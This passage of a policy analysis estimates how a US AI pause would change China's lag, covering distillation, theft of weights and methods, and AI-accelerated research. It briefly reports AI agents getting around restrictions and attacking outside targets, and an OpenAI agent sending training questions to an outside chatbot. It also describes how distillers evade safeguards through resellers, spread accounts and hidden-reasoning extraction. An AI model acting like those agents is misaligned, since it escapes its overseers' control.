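The fivefold ratio is the AI Futures Project's estimate for 2024. It may be too low for late 2026, but models released this year depended partly on research and training done when the ratio was smaller. The tenfold figure comes from Fist and colleagues, who write for the same institute that produced the 16-fold figure. They put the American lead at about eight months and cite an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven more. If a tenfold advantage would produce the full 15-month lead without distillation, then distillation multiplies Chinese effective compute by about 2.9.

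ChinaTalk gives nearly the same figures as the Institute for Progress, six to seven months behind now and 13 to 14 without American help. But its figures cover every kind of drafting, not only distillation. If that reading is correct, distillation can account for only part of the fourfold multiplier.

Chan, the Brookings specialist, thinks distillation improves models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. In the newsletter essay *America First*, mtslive accepts that Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models but points out that American developers have also adopted techniques that Chinese developers invented. The institute's calculation would count gains from better Chinese methods as distillation.

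CNAS is convinced that distillation is a serious threat, but concedes that nobody can measure the gain precisely. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test results are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in fields such as coding and do worse on abstract puzzles. This could be because coding skills are easier to copy, or because Chinese companies concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

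Anthropic's February figures are weak evidence about how DeepSeek caught up, though they are much stronger evidence about MiniMax. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute that February's 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS argues that, split three ways, this is still orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for R1's imitation training. An equal split would give each company eight to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. But DeepSeek had only 150,000 of the exchanges, which would come to about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's own training set.

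The companies' behaviour is better evidence that distillation helps. They paid for huge numbers of exchanges and kept replacing accounts that Anthropic banned, which they would be unlikely to do for no benefit. A multiplier of two to four on followers' compute seems reasonable for everything they learn from leaders, and distillation is probably a large part of that. Even a multiplier of four would only shrink a 16-fold gap in compute to a fourfold one, which followers would have to close in other ways.

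### Attempts to stop it

Developers have tried to make their models' answers less useful to copy. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to get a model to reveal hidden text. These measures also prevent honest users from checking exactly how the model reached an answer.

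Other defences are meant to identify the customer. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to detect patterns of bulk copying. A single request often looks innocent, so the classifiers search for thousands of similar requests from accounts that seem connected. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts.

Anthropic's best evidence that its safeguards against distillation work comes from Zhipu, which tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3. The safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu gave up on Fable. Its researchers then turned to another American company's top model, with an older version of Claude to grade the answers, because they judged the safeguards on both models to be weaker. Anthropic had protected Fable, but Zhipu still released GLM-5.3 in August with cyber skills close to those of Claude Mythos Preview.

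Followers have generally found ways around such defences. They buy access through resellers that hide who the customer is, spread requests across many accounts and providers, and mix them with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. In a different case, a developer tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting Claude's reasoning. Nearly all failed, but it could use the few that worked on a much larger scale. The reported volume of distillation rose sharply between February and September despite the new defences, though part of the increase may be due to better detection.

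No single company can see all of a distillation campaign that spreads across several. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the developers of the models they use, so a developer may miss copying that happens there. American companies also hesitate to share information with each other, because they aren't sure that competition and privacy law allows it. CNAS wants the government to make clear that companies may share this information, as do Fist and colleagues.

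In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that distill American models. Existing export rules may not help much. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat answering requests over the internet as an export it can control, so blacklisting a reseller might not stop American companies from serving it. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency, which would let the government immediately ban such services to particular foreign companies.

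Estimates of the effect of these measures are optimistic. Anthropic argues that the United States could get 12 to 24 months ahead by closing gaps in export controls and stopping distillation. Fist and colleagues think the lead could exceed two years in the best case. Ahmed reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind after Anthropic added new defences in October. Ahmed also relayed reports that hidden reasoning was causing problems for DeepSeek. At the Institute for Progress's conversion rate, a nine-month lag would mean the multiplier had fallen from 4 to about 2.3.

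It is too early to tell whether that is happening. The US government was tightening restrictions on chips and foreign data centres at the same time, which could slow Chinese developers just as much. In early December, Raschka put the best Chinese open model only 93 days behind, but Moonshot had released that model on 4 November and must have done most of the training before the October defences could have affected it. Models that Chinese companies train in 2027 will be a better test.

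### What a pause takes away

A pause does little to stop distillation from closing the existing gap. If American developers stopped improving their models but kept selling them, followers could go on distilling until they came close to the paused frontier. They would also keep the exchanges they had already saved, and Chinese developers could learn from each other's models, as they do now.

In a pause, followers lose distillation's help in moving beyond the current frontier. By the Institute for Progress's numbers, a Chinese developer has to increase its effective compute fourfold to match the frontier with distillation, and 16-fold without it. Its progress should therefore slow near the paused frontier, because no model on sale would be much better than its own. Gradient Flow argues that heavy reliance on distillation already limits how capable Chinese models can become.

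Withholding new models has a similar effect earlier on, since followers can't distill a model they can't access. Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never offered to the general public. But Zhipu still came close to Mythos Preview's cyber skills, using what it learned from a competitor's model. A national pause would be much harder to get around than a pause by one company. If only one company paused, followers could switch to another company's model, perhaps as quickly as MiniMax moved to a new version of Claude.

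A pause might also push followers to develop substitutes for the American models they distill. CNAS notes that China's industry for expert-written data and practice environments is underdeveloped compared with America's, possibly because Chinese companies can get much of what they need from American models. They would have little time to build that industry during a short pause, but a pause of several years would give them both the time and a strong reason to do it. By the time American developers resumed, their competitors might no longer need to distill American models.

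## Catching up through theft of weights and research secrets

A developer that distills a rival's model works only from that model's answers and usually ends up with something weaker. Someone who steals the weights has the model itself, which closes the whole gap at once. Stolen research helps the thief build better models faster for as long as the ideas stay useful.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two things a thief would still need after copying a model's weights. One is enough computing power to run the model. The other is its architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. The thief would skip the training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

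A single server of eight data-centre chips can hold even a model as large as Kimi K3, so a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware to run stolen weights. A state that wanted to run thousands of copies at once, for research or cyberattacks, would need far more chips. Export controls therefore limit what China could do with stolen weights, but they wouldn't make the weights useless.

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it unobserved, just as the user of an open-weight model can. The thief can also see the full reasoning that American developers hide, which makes the stolen model much more useful for training other models through distillation. But the thief falls behind again once the leader builds a better model, unless the thief can train the stolen one further.

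*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that stolen methods can help a rival train better models, whereas stolen weights give it a model to run. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned of this technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful.

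The catch-up formula gives a rough idea of what a stolen method is worth. If the method multiplies the thief's efficiency by *m*, and efficiency would otherwise improve *a*-fold a year, then

time saved in years = ln(*m*) / ln(*a*)

If a follower gets no new chips but becomes six times as efficient each year, a stolen method that triples its efficiency would save it ln(3) / ln(6) years, or about seven months. The follower saves this time only if it has the chips, data and engineers to use the method. It saves less if others would soon have made the same discovery, as OpenAI evidently did with the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview.

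Methods are much harder to guard than weights, mainly because they can be described in so little data. If a company's hardware let only one megabyte a second leave the servers (an assumed limit), copying Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights would take 16 days, which gives the company time to notice. Copying a 50-kilobyte description of a training method would take a twentieth of a second, and a researcher could also remember the method without copying anything.

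Valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an overheard phone call could have given away the central idea of the transformer. The 20 specialists they consulted worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties. The specialists thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as careless former employees and exposed passwords. These concerns are based on expert judgement rather than a count of actual leaks.

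### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers by the people, time and money they put into one operation, and defines a security level (SL) for each group. The table gives the upper end of each group's resources.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
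| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, or one insider with good access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with state support |

A company can reach SL1 largely by using good commercial products. At SL2, it keeps weights only on servers, never on local devices, and encrypts them whenever it moves them. To protect against insiders at SL3, it gives far fewer employees access and requires them to work through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, it isolates the storage and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

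RAND says a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" thwart the attacks that level is meant to stop, but only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to do so. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed more about what states can do than about what criminals can do.

Repeated attempts make theft more likely. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. If a company faced ten of them in a year and each had a 1 percent chance of success (both figures are assumptions), the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent.

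### Where the companies stand

Companies don't say publicly which security level they have reached, so outsiders have to infer it. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common. A company that did this would not meet even SL2.

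Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more optimistic about basic security. They think most leading developers may already have the protections that the first two levels require, and that a company could reach the third without changing drastically. But the top two levels would require shielded rooms, government-style background checks and limits on where researchers can travel, and some of this may be impossible without a government's help.

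Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025, Anthropic aimed to protect the weights of its strongest models from criminal groups and most other attackers, but not from a state that targeted Anthropic specifically. This is roughly SL3 at best on RAND's scale. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns RAND's highest level into requirements for AI data centres, appeared only in May 2026, so probably no company had met those requirements by the end of the year.

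The changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made after the incidents of summer 2026 are weak evidence about theft, because they mostly dealt with agents that attacked outside targets or got around restrictions. Still, in September one of OpenAI's agents managed to send questions from a training run to an outside chatbot. A terabyte of weights is far larger than a few questions, but a stolen method can be almost as short as a question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that internal AI tools can reveal secrets to employees who aren't cleared to see them.

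On this evidence, the leading companies can probably stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Organisations with more experience of spies have failed to keep them out. RAND's examples include serious breaches at American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft.

### Documented leaks and prosecutions

In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for them, and by 8 March copies were circulating online. RAND's report counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. LLaMA is one, and the other is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Anybody could download the copies, so neither leak gave one rival an exclusive advantage. The effect was closer to an open-weight release that the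 developer hadn't chosen.

The best-documented theft of research secrets was by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022, he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal cloud account. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that he took more than 2,000 pages, including detailed designs of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together on one model. The charges concerned know-how for building AI supercomputers, not model weights.

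While still at Google, Ding founded a company in Shanghai called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that when Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office.

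A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his actions would benefit China's government. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for such a serious offence. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

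The American government then took action against Ding's business contacts. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms. Some of the claims in the case are much better established than others:

- The jury found that Ding stole trade secrets, and the judge upheld those seven convictions. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.
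- Prosecutors have not proved that he meant to help the Chinese government. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of those counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).
- The State Department says that Zhisuan knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it. That is a finding by officials and not a verdict.
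- The State Department also says that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

China's commerce ministry said that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, and the Ding case doesn't confirm or refute this. The case proves that one employee could copy files for a year at a company with a large security staff, and nearly two years passed between the first copies and the first charges. It doesn't show that the files helped any Chinese developer catch up. Ding's company, Zhisuan, built a software platform for training models, but it isn't among the companies behind China's leading models.

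No public case from 2025 or 2026 establishes that a government has stolen a frontier model's weights. Governments may not have done it, or the victim may not have noticed or may have kept quiet. RAND found that advanced intruders usually go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

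If Anthropic's account is accurate, Alibaba went to great trouble in 2026 to collect exchanges with Claude for distillation, so it probably didn't have Claude's weights. With the weights, it could have produced the same data on its own servers, without fake accounts and with the full reasoning included. This argument doesn't apply to Chinese intelligence agencies, which could use a stolen model in secret and never share it with a company.

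### How a pause changes the incentive to steal

Since early 2024, the best model in the world has typically kept that position for only about seven weeks, so a stolen frontier model is normally out of date within months. If all the leading companies stop building new models, a stolen model stays level with the best until the pause ends or somebody outside it builds a better one. That makes the weights a more attractive target. It may also make a theft more damaging, depending on how much progress the followers would have made without it.

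The table below uses assumed numbers for illustration. The leader starts nine months ahead, and the yearly chance of theft is 10 percent. A thief who succeeds takes the weights on the first day and runs the model without improving it. The columns before the last show the lead, in months, six months later. The last column is the lead lost to theft multiplied by the 10 percent chance.

| Situation | Lead without theft | Lead after theft | Lost to theft | Expected loss |
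|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Pause, followers keep their speed | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Pause, followers slow to half speed | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Pause, followers stop advancing | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.9 |

Without a pause, the leader is six months ahead of the stolen model by the end of the period, so the theft has shortened its lead by three months. If the leader pauses and the followers keep going at full speed, they would have closed most of the gap anyway, and the theft again shortens the lead by three months. The theft does more damage than that only if the pause slows the followers down. Supporters of a pause hope for this outcome, since they expect followers to depend on the leader's new models and to slow down when those stop coming.

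A thief that could build on the stolen model as easily as on its own models would gain the full nine months in every row, with or without a pause. This is a reason to worry more about a large AI company receiving the weights than about a criminal group, although the criminal group may do more immediate harm.

A pause would also change the chance of theft. A state that expects a stolen model to stay valuable for a year has reason to spend more on stealing it, perhaps mounting an operation that requires SL5 to stop rather than one that SL4 should stop. If this doubled the yearly chance of theft to 20 percent, the expected loss in the half-speed case would rise from 0.6 months to 1.2. But if the paused company used the time to cut the chance to 5 percent, the expected loss would fall to 0.3 months, no more than without a pause.

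A pause makes better security easier to achieve. The strictest measures restrict who can talk to whom and slow research down. Companies resist them while racing, but lose much less by accepting them when they aren't rushing to finish a model. They can also move engineers from training to security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need the top two security levels to plan now for secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers, because all of this could take years to complete. A six-week pause is long enough to remove weights from laptops and reduce the number of people with access, but not to build an isolated data centre.

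A pause in training also means fewer new models to guard, but the existing ones are still at risk. Customers expect to reach them online at any hour, and RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate them. A finished but unreleased model is easier to protect because it can sit on machines with no outside connection, provided the company's own staff aren't using it for their daily work. This partly answers the worry that delaying releases gives thieves more to steal.

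Theft of research secrets may be a larger problem than theft of weights in a pause that stops big training runs but lets other research continue. In the earlier example where the paused companies had produced half of the efficiency gains, losing their discoveries delayed a follower by 18 months. A follower with a well-placed spy in each of those companies could still get most of the discoveries and avoid much of that delay.

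## Estimating the gap after a pause

A pause affects every route to catching up at once, so the separate estimates must be combined into one projection. The most common projection subtracts the length of the pause from the current lead. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind the American ones. By this method, if American developers stopped work and Chinese developers carried on, China would catch up after six and a half months and gain another month's lead with every further month of the pause. Amodei uses the same arithmetic when he says that democracies can slow down by as much time as they are ahead.

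The present lag equals the catch-up time only if Chinese developers advance as quickly without new American models as they do with them.

### Drawing level and pulling ahead

In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant gap for a pause is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide the capabilities of Chinese models into two parts. The homegrown part comes from China's own computing power, researchers and data. The part derived from the United States comes from distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, spying, returning researchers and the use of American models as tools. A national pause doesn't stop smuggling or spying, but it stops the supply of better American models to learn from.

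The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers would be about 13 months behind without distillation, which roughly indicates how far their own work would have taken them. ChinaTalk's December analysis puts China 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting behind American developers. If Chinese developers working alone advanced at the American developers' normal pace, they would reach the level where American developers had paused about 13 months after the pause began.

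They could catch up sooner by distilling the American models already on sale. If distillation kept helping as much as it does now, they would match the American frontier after six and a half months. If it added nothing new, their models would stay at their current level until their own work reached it, and they would match the frontier only after 13 months. The actual time is probably in between, because distillation helps less as the student model approaches its teacher's level. Either way, they would clearly overtake the American models only after 13 months, because they would have no American model beyond the frontier to imitate.

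The table below gives the American lead, in months, at the end of a complete halt. A negative number means that China is ahead.

| Length of the halt | Lead by simple subtraction | Lead if China's own work is 13 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 3.5 to 6.5 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 0.5 to 6.5 |
| 9 months | −2.5 | 0 to 4 |
| 12 months | −5.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 18 months | −11.5 | −5 |
| 24 months | −17.5 | −11 |

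The correction matters most for pauses of about 6 to 12 months. In a pause of 18 months or more, the developers who pause lose their lead under either calculation.

At least one Chinese executive seems to agree that imitation stops at the frontier. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leader. (Another outlet reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.)

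If American developers slowed to half speed instead of stopping, Chinese developers would gain only half a month on them each month, and both estimates of the time to parity would double, to 13 and 26 months. But American developers would keep releasing better models for Chinese developers to distill, so parity would probably come nearer the early end of its range than it would in a complete halt.

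### The rival's pace without help

The later date depends on the assumption that the rival's unaided pace equals the leader's normal pace. Nobody has observed the unaided pace, because Chinese developers have never had to work without American models to learn from. If the rival advances at *u* times the leader's normal speed and the leader at *s* times that speed, a homegrown gap of 13 months closes in 13 / (*u* − *s*) months.

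The table below shows how much this matters. Its baseline is a fivefold yearly increase in computing power and a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. The changes to the rival's growth are assumptions.

| The rival's growth | Unaided pace | Time to pass a halted leader | Time to pass a half-speed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows tenfold a year | 1.25 | 10 months | 17 months |
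| Normal growth | 1 | 13 months | 26 months |
| Algorithms make half their usual progress | 0.8 | 16 months | 43 months |
| No new chips | 0.4 | 32 months | Never |

The third row is a reasonable guess for a national pause that also slows research, because American companies make many of the discoveries that Chinese ones use. The time until the rival overtakes depends much more on the rival's pace in a half-speed pause than in a complete halt. Cutting the rival's pace by a fifth delays overtaking by three months in a halt and by 17 months at half speed.

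The 13-month starting point is also uncertain. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses a nine-to-one American advantage in computing power instead of 16 to one. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a ninefold advantage amounts to a lead of only about ten months. ChinaTalk, by contrast, adds two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Adding two months to both dates would put parity between 8.5 and 15 months into a halt.

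### How much help is left to take away

The range for parity is wide because it is unclear how long followers can keep learning from existing American models. Recent defences against distillation may already have cut off some of this help. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early finding that its defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI said that in its tests, attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 percent of the time and now succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Both companies were assessing their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

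Safeguards against distillation may be having some effect in China. In a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, a person familiar with Z.ai's plans said the safeguards were partly responsible for delaying GLM-5.5, the company's next flagship. Chan, the Brookings specialist, expects the safeguards to slow the further training that produces intermediate releases. He told VOA that restrictions on rented computing power would do more than the safeguards to slow the large pretraining runs that flagship models need. Z.ai faces both, so its delay can't show how much each one matters.

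If the defences keep working, the measured lag should grow from 6.5 months towards 13 even without a pause. The simple subtraction would then give nearly the right answer, because Chinese developers would have little help from American models left to lose. If the defences fail, Chinese developers will enter a pause much closer to the frontier but more dependent on those models.

The defences are likely to work least well for coding. ChinaTalk explains that a company can hide its model's reasoning but not the actions the model takes on a customer's computer, such as editing files and running tests. A follower can train on these actions, check the resulting code automatically and continue with reinforcement learning. A model also needs coding ability to help with AI research or build cyberattacks. A follower could therefore catch up in these skills in closer to six and a half months than 13,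 even if the leader is still comfortably ahead on general tests.

### Cutting computing power

A pause could take computing power away from American developers instead of stopping their work. By the formula for lag given earlier, halving their compute costs

ln(2) / ln(15) = 0.26 years

or about three months, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A lead of 6.5 months would settle at about 3.5 and stay there, provided that the remaining compute then grew at the old rate. Giving up three-quarters of their compute would cost about six months and giving up nine-tenths about ten.

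These setbacks are small compared with the compute lost, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one. ChinaTalk argues from this that restrictions on compute, or on the use of AI in research, would erase a chunk of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. It concludes that the United States could regulate its own developers even without an agreement with China.

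A compute limit could set American developers back much further if it never lets compute grow again. If American compute stayed frozen while algorithms improved threefold a year, American developers would advance at about 40 percent of their normal speed. They would lose about seven months of progress in the first year and another seven in the second.

Having less compute would also slow research, since developers use most of their compute for experiments. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart and that this could make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This implies that research speed scales roughly with the square root of compute, so halving compute would cut research speed by about 30 percent. If the slowdown applied only to algorithmic progress, American developers would lose about a month and a half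 each year on top of the initial three months.

Parrack is nevertheless optimistic. By the same estimate, an American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. China could weaken this argument by pooling several companies' computers. Just four companies of the size Parrack assumes would together have more compute than the American company.

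### Holding back finished models

A rule that delayed each release by six months would not slow American developers' research, but it would deny followers access to the newest six months of models. If a Chinese developer were 6.5 months behind the true frontier, the best American model on sale would be only half a month ahead of its own, so the developer would have very little to learn from that model.

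If a six-month release delay didn't slow Chinese developers at all, they would remain 6.5 months behind the best internal models but only two weeks behind the best public ones. If it slowed them by the full six months, they would be 12.5 months behind the internal models and still 6.5 months behind the public ones. ChinaTalk leans towards the second outcome and expects release delays to preserve the true lead and perhaps widen it.

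That seems right for distillation, but less so for the other ways followers gain. They would still hire researchers, hear about new methods and buy training environments secondhand. The effect would also take time to appear, since Chinese developers would keep using data they had already collected.

ChinaTalk suggests combining release delays with limits on compute. If the leaders lost half their compute and the delay worked fully, the true lead would be around 9.5 months, three months more than today. If the delay had no effect on followers, the lead would shrink to 3.5 months. A government that wanted to protect the lead could therefore introduce the delay first and measure how followers respond before limiting compute.

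### What could shorten the time

Followers can distill from open models instead of American ones, and open models include the full reasoning that developers of closed models hide. As long as these open models are weaker than the paused frontier, they help other followers approach it but have little effect on when someone passes it. A frontier model published by an American company would be the exception. For a pause by one company, the simple subtraction gives a better estimate, because that company's closest competitors are other American companies that do not need distillation.

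Looser chip controls would directly speed up China's work. If Chinese developers doubled their compute at the start of a complete halt, the later date would come after about ten months instead of 13. Tighter controls would push that date back. In November the American government began requiring licences for foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than a very small amount of advanced computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use to train frontier models. By the lag formula, losing that third all at once would add about two months. To add the six months in the title, the rule would presumably also have to prevent a lot of future growth.

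Officials may not enforce the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* presents a middle path between bargaining with China over technology and strictly enforcing the controls as more likely than either. Chinese companies also have alternatives. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* mentions large stockpiles at Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, Nvidia chips stored in Hong Kong, and middlemen who might rent data centres in Japan or Kazakhstan. Anyone estimating the gap after a two-year pause would need to predict American trade policy over those two years.

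A developer that stole the leading model's weights would catch up as soon as it could run the model. A large developer might then move slightly ahead by training the stolen model further, but building a much better model from scratch would still require the compute it lacked before the theft.

A new method that needs little compute could have a similar effect. If a Chinese developer made its training ten times as efficient and kept the method to itself, it would save about ten of the 13 months. According to ChinaTalk, American discoveries far outnumber Chinese ones, but if a pause stopped American research, a larger share of new discoveries would come from China. If the pause covered only large training runs, American researchers could still study and copy a published method.

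Researchers who left paused companies for a rival would speed up its work for as long as they stayed. If they made the rival 25% faster, it would overtake the paused companies in ten months instead of 13. At present, researchers could move in the other direction. A Shanghai investor told Mint that a lack of chips might persuade China's best engineers to change jobs or leave the country. During an American pause, a researcher would have to choose between an American company with plenty of chips but limits on their use and a Chinese company with fewer chips and fewer limits. Developers in other countries might attract more of these researchers, but few have the computers to do frontier research.

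### When AI speeds up AI research

All these projections measure progress in months, which works only if a month of research always brings the same amount of progress. By late 2026, this was no longer true at Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there examining internal test scores, compute and surveys, and interviewing researchers. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

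The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

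Outsiders can't fully check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could give others a roadmap to go faster. Withholding information that could help others catch up is a sensible precaution, but it also makes the public depend on METR's judgement.

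A lag of a given number of months represents more progress when the leader is working faster. Suppose American developers are six and a half months ahead and have worked at twice their old pace over that time. Their lead then represents 13 months of progress at the old pace. A rival still working at the old pace would need 13 months to cover it, even with the help it gets today, while a rival also working at twice that pace would need six and a half.

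The next table assumes that both sides begin at twice the old pace and that the rival keeps all the help it has now. In the rows where the rival accelerates further, its speed doubles smoothly over the year.

| The leader | The rival | Time until they are level |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stays at twice the old pace | 6.5 months |
| Stops | Accelerates further | 5.5 months |
| Returns to the old pace | Stays at twice the old pace | 13 months |
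| Returns to the old pace | Moves at once to three times the old pace | 6.5 months |
| Stays at twice the old pace | Accelerates further | 13 months |

In the last row, the leader never slows down. It loses its whole lead in about 13 months only because it declines a further speed-up that its rival accepts. If the rival could sustain the same speed-up without American help, the later catch-up date under a complete halt would move from 13 months to about ten.

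The most serious difficulty for proposals to limit the use of AI in AI research is that the leader gives up its most productive research tool and loses its lead faster as the rival's tools improve. How much this matters depends on whether the rival can get a similar speed-up.

So far the evidence is mixed. METR assessed only Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models in its analysis of the index. The other developers may have accelerated less, but METR also considered that the index may have understated Anthropic's older models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. None of this gives a separate figure for Chinese developers.

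Chinese developers have two disadvantages in using AI to speed up research. Running thousands of AI assistants takes compute that they also need for experiments, and they can't use the strongest American models. Much of Anthropic's acceleration came with internal models it hadn't released, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out. But people still direct the research and use these models mainly as assistants, which a company can also do with a somewhat weaker model. Chinese developers could use their own models this way, or American ones they reach through resellers. If the speed-up depends on reaching a certain level of capability, they should get much of it when their models reach that level, and a long American halt would give them time to do so.

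Some observers expect research to accelerate much further very soon. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The same post quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in that conclusion. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

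If these forecasts are right, projections that assume constant speeds should not extend beyond a few months. A small lead at the start of a rapid acceleration could become very large. That would make it more dangerous to let a less careful developer reach that point first, and more valuable to slow down before anyone reaches it. If bottlenecks such as slow experiments hold research back, the earlier tables remain a fair guide.

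### Progress made up after the pause

A one-year halt rarely delays AI by a full year, because developers can make up some of the lost progress when it ends. This is called rebound. If a pause lasts *T* months, developers work at a fraction *s* of their normal speed during it, and they later recover a share *b* of the lost progress, then

net delay = *T* × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *b*)

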